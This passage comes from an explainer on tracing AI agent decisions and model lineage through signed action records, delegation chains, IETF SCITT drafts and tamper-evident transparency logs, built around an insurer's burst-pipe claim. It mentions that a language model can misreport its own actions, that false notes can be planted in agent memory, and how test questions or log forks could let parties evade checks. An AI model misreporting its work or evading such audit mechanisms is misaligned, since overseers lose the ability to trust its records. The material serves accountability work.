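The insurer has an easier task than the sharing site because the contractor has named a parent, so there is only one pair to test. Suppose 95% of such declarations are true and Stemma's error rates apply. If the models match, the probability that the declaration is true rises to 99.9%. If they don't, it falls to about 70%, because Stemma misses one true relative in eight. If there is no match, the insurer should ask for the contractor's training files before accusing it of a false declaration. A match is weaker evidence if the contractor might have used a close relative of the model it named, since Stemma would probably still report a match.

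The insurer can add the result to the shared records as its own attestation, next to the contractor's. Others can judge the result only if the entry includes the hashes of both models, the test and its version, the comparison models, the score and the threshold. The entry should identify the questions only by a hash, because publishing them would help the next contractor train its model to evade them.

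Such an entry supports one link in the model's lineage. It doesn't include the steps between the two models, their dates or the data used.

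## Recording what agents do and pass to one another

Bills of materials, dataset records and ancestry tests concern how the insurer's components were made. To explain one refusal, the insurer also needs to know what its agents did that day, including what each one received and passed on.

Most business software already keeps logs of this sort. OpenTelemetry, a widely used format, records each operation's inputs and outputs and which operation triggered it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, studied 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces from an NVIDIA research assistant and found three weaknesses. Anyone with access to the storage can change, delete or reorder entries unnoticed. An entry names a function but doesn't prove which agent ran it. The log also holds the full text of inputs and outputs, so sharing it exposes customers' data. An action record, a signed record of one step with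 links to the steps it drew on, addresses all three.

### The fields of an action record

Suppose the insurer's system handles the burst-pipe claim on 9 April, and the orchestrating agent asks the fraud company for a score. The record of that step could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The orchestrating agent, run by the insurer |
| Model version | The hosted model's version name, and the hash of the agent's prompt |
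| Input | Hashes of the invoice data and the policy's start date |
| Output | Hash of the reply: a score of 88 and a short reason |
| Tool called | The fraud company's scoring agent |
| Authority | The insurer's permission for this agent to send claim details to that company |
| Parent records | Reading the invoice; looking up the policy |
| Time | 9 April 2026, 14:02:31 |
| Signature | The insurer's, over all the other fields |

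The software around the model should write this record, because a language model can misreport its own actions.

The hashes let an investigator check that one agent received exactly what another produced, but only if the insurer hashes each item separately. A single hash of the whole request would match neither the hash of the invoice data nor the hash of the start date. Two programs can also write the same data with the fields in a different order and get different hashes. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), a draft format for action records, therefore requires a standard way of writing the data before hashing it. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) leaves the method to each company, so the insurer and the fraud company could hash the same request and get different hashes.

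A record's parents are the earlier records it drew on, which may not include the one just before it. Many formats put the previous record's hash into each new record. This exposes a deletion from the middle, but it establishes only the order of the records. The agent may look up a policy clause just before it asks for the fraud score, for example, without using the clause in the request. An investigator who had only the order of events would have to guess which earlier steps mattered.

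*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) distinguishes between the times when an action finished, when the recording software captured it, and when an independent log accepted the record. The insurer supplies the first two times itself, so an outsider who suspects that the insurer wrote the record after the complaint would need to check the log's time.

### The burst-pipe claim in five records

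The system takes five steps to draft the refusal, and each produces a record:

1. **R1.** The document-reading agent reads the scan and returns a repair date of 4 March.
2. **R2.** The orchestrating agent uses the tool server to look up the policy, which began on 15 March.
3. **R3.** The orchestrating agent searches the index of 9 April and finds a clause that excludes earlier damage.
4. **R4.** The orchestrating agent sends the invoice data and the start date to the fraud company, and gets back 88.
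5. **R5.** The orchestrating agent gives all of this to the hosted model and drafts the refusal.

The parent links produce this graph, which starts from the result:

```
R5  Draft the refusal            hosted model
 |
 |-- R1  Read the invoice        scan; invoice-reader 9f2c...e41a
 |
 |-- R2  Look up the policy      customer database, via tool server
 |
 |-- R3  Find the clause         index of 9 April
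 |
 `-- R4  Get the fraud score     R1 and R2
      |
      `-- ?  How the fraud company arrived at 88
```

R1 contains the model file's hash, which also appears in the bill of materials, so it links this graph to the model's build-time history.

The graph breaks at R4. If the fraud company returns only a number and a short reason, R4 is only the insurer's account of the exchange, and the company could deny that it ever sent 88. The top three rows here correspond to the three levels of evidence from the other party in Mih's draft, and the bottom row goes beyond them.

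| What the fraud company supplies | What the insurer can then show |
|---|---|
| An unsigned score | Its own account of the request and the reply |
| A signed acknowledgement of the request | The company received these claim details |
| A signed score, tied to the request | The company returned 88 for these details |
| Its own action records as well | Which model and data the company says it used |

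Software that works out the level under Mih's rules checks only that the record contains a well-formed reference to the other party's statement, so someone still has to check the signature on that statement. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the caller can add its signature to the same record of the call. If both companies sign, neither can later claim that the other agreed to a different version.

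Zhou points out that one missing record stops an investigator from tracing anything after it back to the start. This holds for a single chain, but R5 has four parents, and the gap affects only the path through R4. The misread date also reached the refusal directly from R1, so the insurer can explain this refusal without the fraud company's help. It would need that help to explain a refusal based only on a high score.

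### Capturing records inside one organisation

PROV-AGENT, a recording system from Souza and colleagues, shows how software can collect such a graph automatically. It extends W3C PROV with two kinds of activity, an agent's use of a tool and a call to a model. PROV's `wasInformedBy` link joins the tool use to the model call that informed it. The same graph records ordinary computing steps as activities and their data as entities, so an investigator can trace a model's answer back to a sensor reading without switching systems.

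A developer adds one line above each function that the agent can call, and the software then saves the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. These functions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The developer also wraps the program's connection to the language model to capture the details of each call. Neither method relies on the model to report what it did, but if a developer forgets to add the line above a function, the graph will be missing that function's runs.

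In the 3D-printing example, a physics model predicts what would happen if the printer made each possible adjustment, another program scores the options, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses one. Souza and colleagues ran five queries on a workflow that imitates this process:

- Trace a decision back to the sensor data and the experiment's settings.
- For layer 2, find the decision, the scores of the available options and the model's stated reasoning.
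- Find the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.
- Follow a decision forward to the later ones it fed into.
- Trace an error back to its origin and forward to every result it affected.

The last query is the one the insurer needs to trace the wrong date.

Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that the graph contains the right links for these questions, but it doesn't report how much the recording slows the work or how many links are missed. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

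PROV-AGENT gathers all its records in one database and doesn't sign them. That may be enough for laboratories that trust each other. But the fraud company has little reason to put its records in the insurer's database or to believe what it finds there.

### Signed agent cards

Before two companies' agents exchange anything, each needs to know which agent it is dealing with. Under the agent-to-agent (A2A) protocol, an agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file on its website with the agent's name, address and skills. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, object that most cards are only descriptions, which anyone can forge. They add an identifier and a signature:

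agent ID = H(public key ‖ owner's domain ‖ time)

identity proof = Sign(agent ID ‖ skills)

Another agent can recompute the ID and check the signature with the public key on the card. If an attacker adds a skill, the check fails.

The signature alone doesn't prove who issued the card, because the key that verifies it is on the same card. Anyone can generate a key, put the fraud company's domain into the formula and sign the result. The card is convincing only if it is on the fraud company's website or if someone registered the key in advance, as Malkapuram and colleagues assume. The signature also doesn't cover the agent's address. An intruder who could edit the website could redirect requests to another server without invalidating the card, although that server couldn't sign replies with the real agent's key.

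In this design, each agent signs a short event for every action and adds it to an append-only log. An agent that receives a request checks that the caller's event is in the log and verifies its signature against the caller's card. It then repeats both checks for each earlier event, and refuses the request if any check fails.

Malkapuram and colleagues work through an application for FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. In five of its 11 events, agents start the process, list the equipment, scan it for weaknesses, assemble a security plan and package the evidence. The other six are approvals by people. The event for the security plan links to the event before it, in which a security officer accepts the remaining risks. It also has separate links to the equipment list and the scan, so an auditor can see both the order of events and the plan's sources. The example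 is a design on paper, with no measurements of how fast it would run.

Zhou proposes a certificate that covers more than the card does, naming the agent's model and including a hash of its complete tool list. Whenever the agent requests access, the control software hashes the current list and compares the result with the certificate's hash. When the supplier's Tuesday update adds the currency function, the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses access until someone at the insurer approves a new certificate. But if a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its published name, version and interface, which leaves the same gap as a list of permitted tools.

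These checks are fast. On an Apple M2 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, Zhou's software verified a chain of certificates in about 97 microseconds. Another version took 13.8 milliseconds but lets a company prove chosen facts about its agent, such as that it runs an approved model, without revealing the rest of the certificate. Writing a record took 0.45 milliseconds, and checking 100,000 of them took 3.5 seconds. In a test with five agents and real calls to Claude models, the checks and records together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

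### Who gave the agent permission

An agent can prove its identity and still lack permission for what it does. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents departed from the instructions.

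A delegation chain records who passed which permissions to whom. In Zhou's scheme, every chain starts with a person or an organisation. An agent can start a helper agent, but it can't give the helper more access, a wider choice of models or a higher request rate than it has itself. The number of further handovers allowed must also fall at each step. If the insurer allows its orchestrating agent two more handovers, a helper started by that agent can have at most one, and the next helper can't pass permissions on.

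Permissions can change during a task, for example when a person approves a payment that an agent couldn't make alone. An action record should therefore name the permission in force when the agent acted. Emirdag's format has fields for the scope and expiry of the agent's access token, and for the credentials that connect the agent to the person it acts for.

A person who approves an agent's action needs to sign the approval themselves. Toraman's format has fields for the approver's name and the time of approval, but the company running the agent signs the record, so outsiders must trust the company that the person approved anything. Toraman says the record doesn't show that a named person authorised the exact action beforehand. In the FedRAMP example, each official signs their own approval. The insurer could likewise add a sixth record, in which the employee signs the hash of the draft refusal.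 This would show exactly which text the employee approved.

### Checking a step by running it again

A signed record can name one model when the agent used another. If the insurer suspects this, it can run the step again with the same input and compare the answers. This requires the true input, so Zhou has the agent that sent the input also sign it. The agent under suspicion then can't substitute a different input unless the sender helps it.

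The comparison works only if the model gives much the same answer twice. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, using 100 prompts with ten repetitions and the temperature set to zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. The paper reports 5,400 calls, although that design would need 9,000, so the exact sample is unclear. Zhou then compared pairs of answers character by character:

match = positions with the same character ÷ length of the longer answer

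| Answers compared | Mean match |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Different models | 0.114 |

The most repeatable model scored 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, so the spread in scores matters more than the ranking.

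The measure exaggerates how much the content varies, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character out of position. When Zhou counted shared words instead, answers from the same model scored 0.71 on average and answers from different models 0.32. A single comparison still isn't reliable, because even at the best cut-off for shared words, the rates of rejecting genuine answers and accepting another model's answers add up to 41%.

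Running more prompts helps if the genuine model passes consistently. Suppose a substitute passes n independent checks in a row. With 99% confidence, the share of similar prompts on which it would fail is then at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

That is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. With a model like Kimi K2.5, the genuine model would often fail too, so a threshold strict enough to catch substitutes would also reject honest records.

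Zhou recommends structured outputs, such as code or database queries, because models repeat them more exactly. But such outputs can also make a substituted model harder to detect. The gap between same-model and different-model answers was widest for mathematics, at 12.2 times, and narrowest for JSON, a structured data format, at 2.6 times, probably because different models also produce similar JSON. If the insurer's agent returned only "refuse" or "pay", its decisions would be easy to repeat, but many other models would give the same ones.

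In the burst-pipe case, the insurer can rerun R1 because it holds the model file and the scan. It can rerun R5 only if the hosted model hasn't changed, and it needs the fraud company's help to rerun the scoring. Zhou shows that if nobody can check one agent's work, no agent that depends on it can be fully verified. A rerun of R5 could confirm that the hosted model responded properly to a score of 88, but not that the fraud company's declared model would have given that score.

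### When an old note shapes a later decision

Many agents keep notes between tasks. Suppose the orchestrating agent saves the note "repair predates policy, possible fraud" after the burst-pipe claim in April. The insurer later corrects the date and pays, but nobody removes the note. In July the same customer claims for a stolen bicycle, and the agent finds the note and recommends a fraud investigation. The dates in the July claim are all correct, so without a record linking the recommendation to the April claim, an investigator can't tell where the suspicion came from.

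To preserve that link, the insurer should record every change to the memory as an action, with the note as its output. The note's parent is R5, and the July recommendation lists the note among its parents. When the insurer corrects the April claim, it can follow the links forward from R1, find the note and withdraw it before July.

The chain of layer decisions in the printing example is a simple case of this, and a query can follow an error through thousands of layers. A claims agent's memory is harder to trace because the agent selects a few notes from a large store. The record needs to identify those notes, since the store could contain thousands that the agent never saw.

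Agents also rewrite their notes. In PROV, an edited note is a new entity whose parent is the old version. If an agent condenses fifty notes into a summary, all fifty are the summary's parents, even if one sentence from one of them accounts for the harm. The graph narrows the search to those fifty notes, but someone still has to read them to find the sentence.

The other safeguards help little against a false note planted in the agent's memory. Zhou's certificate check deliberately ignores changes in memory, because otherwise the agent would need a new certificate after every claim. The false note therefore triggers no alarm, and the insurer has to rely on action records to find it afterwards. Emirdag's format has one hash for the agent's whole input. The hash can confirm that the insurer's copy of the input is accurate, but it doesn't identify which part came from memory.

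### The drafts at the IETF

In 2026, several people proposed formats for these records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The formats from Mih, Toraman and Emirdag all build on SCITT, an IETF architecture for transparency logs. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording a whole stretch of conversation with an agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an overall architecture that such formats could fit into.

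All of these are individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit one, a version is valid for at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress.

| Draft | Who records | Actions that the system blocks | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mih | Software that controls or observes the action | Recorded, along with errors and timeouts | The record is intact, and its claims don't exceed the evidence in it |
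| Toraman | Control software at the company running the agent | Recorded as `BLOCKED` | The record is intact, and a particular key signed it |
| Emirdag | The company running the agent; an independent custodian keeps the log | No separate outcome for them | The contents, signature and position in the sequence, and whether numbers are missing |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Software that records the conversation | Included if they occur in the conversation | The recording is the one that its producer signed |
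| Kühlewind and Birkholz | The user, the agent and the outside service, each for its own part | Depends on the record format | Whether the separate accounts agree |

When the agent refuses the burst-pipe claim, it completes an action. If it tries to prepare a payment above its limit and the control software stops the attempt, the action is blocked. Mih argues that a log containing only completed actions can't show that the controls ever worked. Emirdag's format could record the blocked payment as `failed`, but a reader couldn't distinguish it from a payment that failed because the network was down.

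The formats also differ on when an action counts as finished. In Toraman's draft, `EXECUTED` means that the system sent or attempted the action. Mih's format separates "dispatched" from "confirmed", and the record of a confirmed action must include a hash of the actual response. If the insurer sends a payment instruction and the bank never answers, the payment can't be recorded as "confirmed" under Mih's rules.

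For lineage, the most important difference is how many parents a record can have. R5 needs four. Mih allows a list of references to other records. Emirdag has a field for only one parent, but a record can also list the tool calls made during an action, so R1 to R4 could go there. In Toraman, a record links only to the previous one in the sequence. That draft also has no field for a hash of the output, and the insurer couldn't add one because the draft requires software to reject records with extra fields. Toraman's format suits a company that wants to prove what its controls decided, but it wouldn't produce the graph of the burst-pipe claim.

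Kühlewind and Birkholz come closest to solving the problem at R4. They argue that an agent's records about itself can be useful but can't settle a dispute with another party. In their architecture, each request carries a shared identifier and identifies who is acting and on whose behalf. The insurer and the fraud company would each keep their own records of the call, and an auditor could match them by the identifier. If the insurer recorded 88 and the fraud company recorded 38, the auditor would see the conflict but couldn't tell from the records which number was right.

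*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session aimed at forming a working group on the subject. Mih's draft reached its sixth revision in November, but Mih filed intellectual-property disclosures about it in July, so a company should check the licensing terms before building on it. For now, the insurer and the fraud company would have to specify a format in their contract, including which items to hash and which replies the fraud company must sign.

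## Joining the records in a log that outsiders can check

Even if the insurer and the fraud company agree on a format for their action records, each still keeps its records on its own computers and signs them with its own key. The insurer could hide the misread date by deleting R1 and signing a new version with the date 3 April, and the new signature would be valid. The companies therefore need a log that its own operator can't rewrite unnoticed.

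### Why a hash chain isn't enough

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

Here eᵢ is entry i and c₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the insurer's log has eight entries:

1. The contractor's attestation about the document-reading model
2. The bill of materials for the document-reading agent
3. R1, reading the invoice
4. R2, looking up the policy
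5. R3, finding the clause
6. R4, getting the fraud score
7. R5, drafting the refusal
8. The employee's signed approval

An intruder who changes only entry 3 breaks the chain, because c₃ no longer matches. The insurer, however, can change entry 3 and recompute c₃ to c₈ in well under a second. The new chain is as valid as the old one. The insurer can also delete entries 7 and 8, since the first six entries still form a valid chain.

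An outsider who has kept a copy of c₈ can detect both tricks, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value and the shortened one never reaches c₈. But checking a single record takes a lot of data. To confirm that R1 is in the chain, the customer's lawyer needs c₂ and the hash of every later entry. For a record in the middle of a log with a billion entries, those hashes would take up 16 gigabytes.

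### Proving that one record is in the log

A hash tree, the structure that let the seller commit to its invoices without publishing them, makes the proof much smaller. Over the eight entries it looks like this:

```
                      root
               /                \
          h1-4                    h5-8
         /    \                  /    \
      h12      h34            h56      h78
      / \      / \            / \      / \
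    h1   h2  h3   h4        h5   h6  h7   h8
```

Each hash in the bottom row covers one entry, and each hash above covers the two below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The formulas here omit them for brevity.

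To prove that R1 is entry 3, the log's operator gives the lawyer R1 and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The lawyer computes h₃, h₃₄, h₁₋₄ and the root in turn, then compares the result with the root the operator published.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂(n) hashes for n entries. For a billion entries, that is 960 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

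Every new entry changes the root. The operator therefore signs a checkpoint from time to time, stating the log's size and its current root. Suppose it signed one just after the fraud score came back, when the log had six entries, and a regulator saved a copy. The log now has eight entries. The two roots are

old root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₆)

new root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈))

The operator sends the regulator h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The regulator computes both roots and compares them with the two checkpoints. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the insurer had altered R1 in the meantime, it could not feasibly find three hashes that produce both roots.

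This consistency proof contains at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For a log of a billion entries, it takes at most 992 bytes, however long ago the regulator last checked. The proof also exposes a shortened log, because the operator can't extend a six-entry log to match a saved eight-entry checkpoint without restoring the same two entries.

### Witnesses

An operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose the insurer runs the log and shows the regulator a version with an extra entry recording that an employee checked the scan by eye, but shows the fraud company a version without it. Entries are only ever added to each version, so both readers always receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can defeat their auditing in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

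If the regulator and the fraud company compared checkpoints, they would find two different roots for the same size of log, both signed by the insurer. Readers rarely know of one another, so witnesses make the comparison for them. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness checks each new checkpoint against the last one it signed for that log and signs only if the two are consistent. The witness needs to store only that last checkpoint, and it never looks at the entries.

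One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. To rule out two versions, a reader requires signatures from several witnesses. If there are m witnesses and the reader requires k signatures, then any two accepted checkpoints share at least

2k − m

witnesses. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting checkpoints, so the operator needs the help of at least that many dishonest ones. With five witnesses and four required signatures, three would have to cheat. With only two required signatures, none would, because the operator could show each version to a different pair. A high requirement has a cost, though. If the reader requires four signatures out of five and two witnesses are offline, nobody can accept a new checkpoint.

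The log can pass on the witnesses' signatures with its proofs, so a reader needn't contact the witnesses. Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, points out that this protects even a reader who is offline. It also says that running several complete logs instead of using witnesses is more expensive and gives the operators more opportunity to mislead readers.

Witnesses have to be independent of one another as well as of the log. TrustFabric, a team that develops witness software, has placed 15 small witness devices with custodians around the world. But transparency.dev counts all 15 as a single source of trust, because TrustFabric operates the network. In April 2026, TrustFabric was still preparing its main production witness.

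### Certificate Transparency

The best-established system of this kind protects websites. A browser relies on a certificate to tell which public key belongs to a site, and companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates. If a criminal tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for the insurer's domain, the criminal can impersonate the insurer's website. Certificate Transparency, which McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, dates to 2013, makes such certificates visible:

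1. The certificate authority submits each certificate to one or more public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp.
3. The browser can refuse a certificate that comes without timestamps.
4. The insurer, or a service it hires, reads the logs and looks for certificates for its domain that it never requested.

The log may issue a timestamp before it has added the certificate. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, its signature on the timestamp is evidence against the log.

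None of this stops an authority from issuing a bad certificate. The insurer learns of it only if somebody is watching the logs, and then has to get the certificate revoked by other means. A log of model attestations would have the same limits.

Running these logs has become easier. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, has moved to a design that stores each log mostly as fixed files, which ordinary web servers can deliver. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date for Let's Encrypt's older logs.

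Signatures that resist quantum computers will make logs harder to run, because they are much larger than today's. Google announced in February 2026 that, for this reason, Chrome was working with partners on certificates built around hash trees. A log of AI components would grow too, since each of its statements has at least one signature. Inclusion proofs would stay small because they consist of hashes.

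### Rekor

Rekor is the log behind Sigstore, the service for signing software and models. If the contractor signs the document-reading model with Sigstore, it can run a monitoring program that reports every new signature under its name, including any the contractor didn't make. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to make this program ready for production use. Purdue University checks that existing entries in Rekor aren't changed or removed, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*.

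Sigstore released Rekor v2, a redesign of its log, in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new log also consists of fixed files and that the operator periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one. Rekor v2 adds entries in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for the inclusion proof. The first release had no witnesses, but version 2.0.1 enabled them a month later, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

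The new version has no search index, although Sigstore plans a separate service for that. It also doesn't store attestations, so Sigstore advises users to keep them next to the files they describe. Someone tracing a model's history therefore can't use Rekor to find the contractor's attestation from the model alone, but can confirm that an attestation they already have is in the log.

### SCITT

Rekor and Certificate Transparency each handle particular kinds of entry. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general architecture for signed statements about any product. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define the roles, which for the document-reading model would work as follows:

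1. The contractor, as issuer, writes a statement that the model with hash `9f2c...e41a` came from the laboratory's base model and the bought invoices. The statement can be in any format, including CycloneDX, SPDX or SLSA.
2. The contractor adds its own identifier and a name for the subject, such as `invoice-reader-2026-02`, and signs everything. This is the signed statement.
3. The contractor sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
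4. The service adds the statement to the log as a new entry.
5. The service returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root. The contractor delivers the receipt and the signed statement with the model.
6. The insurer, as relying party, recomputes the root from the statement and the proof, and checks the signature with a key it already trusts. It doesn't need to contact the service.
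7. An auditor with access to the log replays it from the start and checks that each entry met the policy in force at the time.

In the RFC's own example, the receipt is for the last of eight entries and contains three hashes.

A policy can range from accepting every statement with a recognised signature to accepting only statements from suppliers that the service has vetted. The service must record the policy in the log and always apply the latest recorded version. If it quietly relaxed its rules for one supplier, an auditor could find the entry that broke them.

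If the contractor doesn't want competitors to read its training settings, it can register a hash of the statement's contents and give the full text only to customers. It can also register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

After verifying the receipt, the insurer can also verify the contractor's signature itself and apply its own rules, for example by rejecting any model whose statement lacks a root hash for the training data. The RFC makes clear that a valid receipt doesn't make a statement true.

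Microsoft runs a log of this kind for its own code signing in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE evaluates the registration policy and holds the signing keys, so the operator can't make an exception to the policy without compromising the hardware. A dishonest operator could still drop entries, because after a serious failure the operator can start a successor log from a saved copy, and it could choose a copy made before those entries were added. Microsoft therefore recommends in its documentation that customers keep their old receipts and check that the entries are still there whenever the log's identity changes.

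### What RFC 9943 leaves out

The RFC doesn't cover how participants find statements or learn of changes. Suppose the contractor discovers in May that most of the invoices are American and registers a corrected statement. The RFC recommends using the same issuer and subject identifiers, so that anyone who reads both statements can connect them. But the insurer has only the February statement, and the receipt for that statement is still valid. The insurer won't learn of the correction unless the contractor tells it or it regularly checks the right log.

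Tracing the lineage further back is harder. The contractor's statement identifies the base model by its hash, but the laboratory may have registered its own statement with a different service, under a subject name it made up. The RFC notes that issuers might agree on common names but doesn't explain how. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's list of documents, listed 39 related drafts in November 2026. Two deal with identifying statements and deriving subjects independently, and about 15 concern AI agents.

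The RFC also leaves these matters to others:

- how a party withdraws a compromised key
- how a relying party decides which issuers to trust
- who is liable when a statement turns out to be false
- how the log's data structure prevents an operator from showing different versions

The RFC requires that everyone see the same log, but it lets each service choose how to ensure this. If a service has no witnesses or comparable protection, its receipt could belong to a version of the log that only the insurer has seen.

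A companion document, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, specifies how software communicates with a transparency service. By November the IETF had approved it and was editing it for publication. In a May draft, Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) warn that if a service discards its old public keys, old receipts can become impossible to check. Insurance disputes can last years, so the insurer should save the service's public key with each receipt.

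### One public log

The companies in the insurer's system could all register their statements and action records in a single public log. This design is the easiest to audit because each company has one log to monitor and one set of witnesses to trust. A link between two records is a hash in the same log, and a search service could connect all the statements about a model. Rekor shows that such a log can be free to use and return a proof within seconds.

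The log's weakness is that its operator can refuse entries. Witnesses can't prevent this because they never see rejected statements. An operator that competed with the laboratory could reject the laboratory's attestations, and the log would still look sound. An issuer can use another log if there are enough of them. Certificate Transparency has several, but *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* reports that most certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt mainly use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

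Confidentiality is the other problem. The insurer could register only hashes, but the number and timing of its entries would still be public.

### Linked logs

Each company could instead keep a private log and publish only its checkpoints. Mih (2026) proposes a format for this in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*. Every checkpoint includes the log's current size and a commitment to all its entries, and repeats those two values from the previous checkpoint. A witness checks that the previous values match the last checkpoint it accepted, and verifies a consistency proof. If the values don't match, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering.

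Suppose the insurer handles 2,000 claims a day and makes six records for each. Each day it adds 12,000 entries to its own log and publishes 24 checkpoints, one an hour. Outsiders can learn the size of the log from the checkpoints, but nothing about any claim.

The company must state the longest gap it will leave between checkpoints, so that outsiders can notice if one is missing. The gap also limits backdating. If the customer complains on 20 April, the insurer can no longer insert a backdated record among the entries for 9 April, because witnesses have signed every checkpoint since then. It could have done so only until the next checkpoint, which came within about an hour.

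The private logs become a shared ledger when their entries refer to one another. If the fraud company signs the reply containing its score and R4 includes the hash of that signed reply, R4 must have been created after the reply, whatever the companies' clocks showed. The insurer can also add the fraud company's signed checkpoints to its own log, so that it has evidence of the earlier version if the fraud company later rewrites its history.

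An investigator would follow the refusal through the logs like this:

1. Get R5 from the insurer, with an inclusion proof, and check it against a witnessed checkpoint.
2. Follow R5's links to R1 and R4, and check those in the same way.
3. Use the model hash in R1 to find the contractor's attestation, then check its receipt.
4. Use the hash in R4 to ask the fraud company for its reply and the records behind it, then check them against its own checkpoints.

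The proofs are tiny, but the investigator depends on each company's cooperation. If the fraud company refuses at step 4, a witness can't supply the missing record, because witnesses have no copies of the entries. A company can also leave a record out or keep a second log that no witness knows about. Mih acknowledges both limits.

Mih argues that registering thousands of records a day with a central service would cost too much and take too long. That seems overstated, since the newer public logs are cheap to run, but the confidentiality argument is strong enough on its own. The design is still new. Its first draft appeared in August 2026, and in November the IETF working group adopted a draft of the proof format it relies on.

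There is little experience with joining records in this way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, document and audit machine-learning systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The mechanisms rarely connected run-time evidence with the history of how a model was built.

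### A blockchain

In a blockchain, many computers keep copies of the same log and follow a protocol to agree on each new batch of entries, called a block. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can add an entry by paying a fee. A permissioned blockchain admits only approved members.

The best argument for a public blockchain is that nobody owns it. A log operator can refuse a laboratory's statements, change its terms or go out of business. On a large blockchain, many independently run computers would have to reject an entry to block it for long, and copies of the record would outlast any one company. This matters for model lineage because people may keep building on a model long after its makers have gone.

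Storing every record on a blockchain would be expensive and would make the records public, so a practical design stores only a root hash there, which is known as anchoring. The contractor would build a hash tree over its attestation, the base model's hash, the invoices' root hash and the new model's hash, then put the tree's root in one transaction. A company that fine-tuned the model again would include this root in its own tree. Someone with the underlying records could then check the order in which the whole family of models was made without relying on any company's log.

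Anchoring can also protect an existing log. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies this idea to Rekor, with Ethereum as the witness. The IETF's list of SCITT drafts includes a proposal for using Bitcoin to prove dates. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for secure information technology, lists blockchains alongside witnesses as a defence against logs that show different versions to different readers.

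Hinds and Torres-Arias, who both worked on Sigstore, argue against blockchains in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*. They grant that decentralisation is a clear advantage, but object that users must pay fees and guard a secret key, and that someone who gains a majority of the network's power could attack it. They also argue that blockchains are less decentralised in practice, since many programs reach Ethereum through the same few companies. Permissioned blockchains avoid the fees but bring back gatekeepers.

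Some of these objections are weaker for AI companies than for the volunteer programmers Hinds and Torres-Arias had in mind. The insurer can afford to guard a key, and one transaction a day would cover all 12,000 of its records. But the objection about gatekeepers applies to any user.

| | One public log | Linked company logs | Anchoring in a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can keep an entry out | The operator | Each company, from its own log | Whoever builds the tree; a large share of the network could block the root |
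| Who can read it | Everyone, unless issuers register only hashes | The company and those it chooses; witnesses see only checkpoints | Everyone can read the root; the company controls the records |
| Cost | Low for users; the operator pays | Each company runs a log and publishes a few checkpoints | A log, plus a fee for each root |
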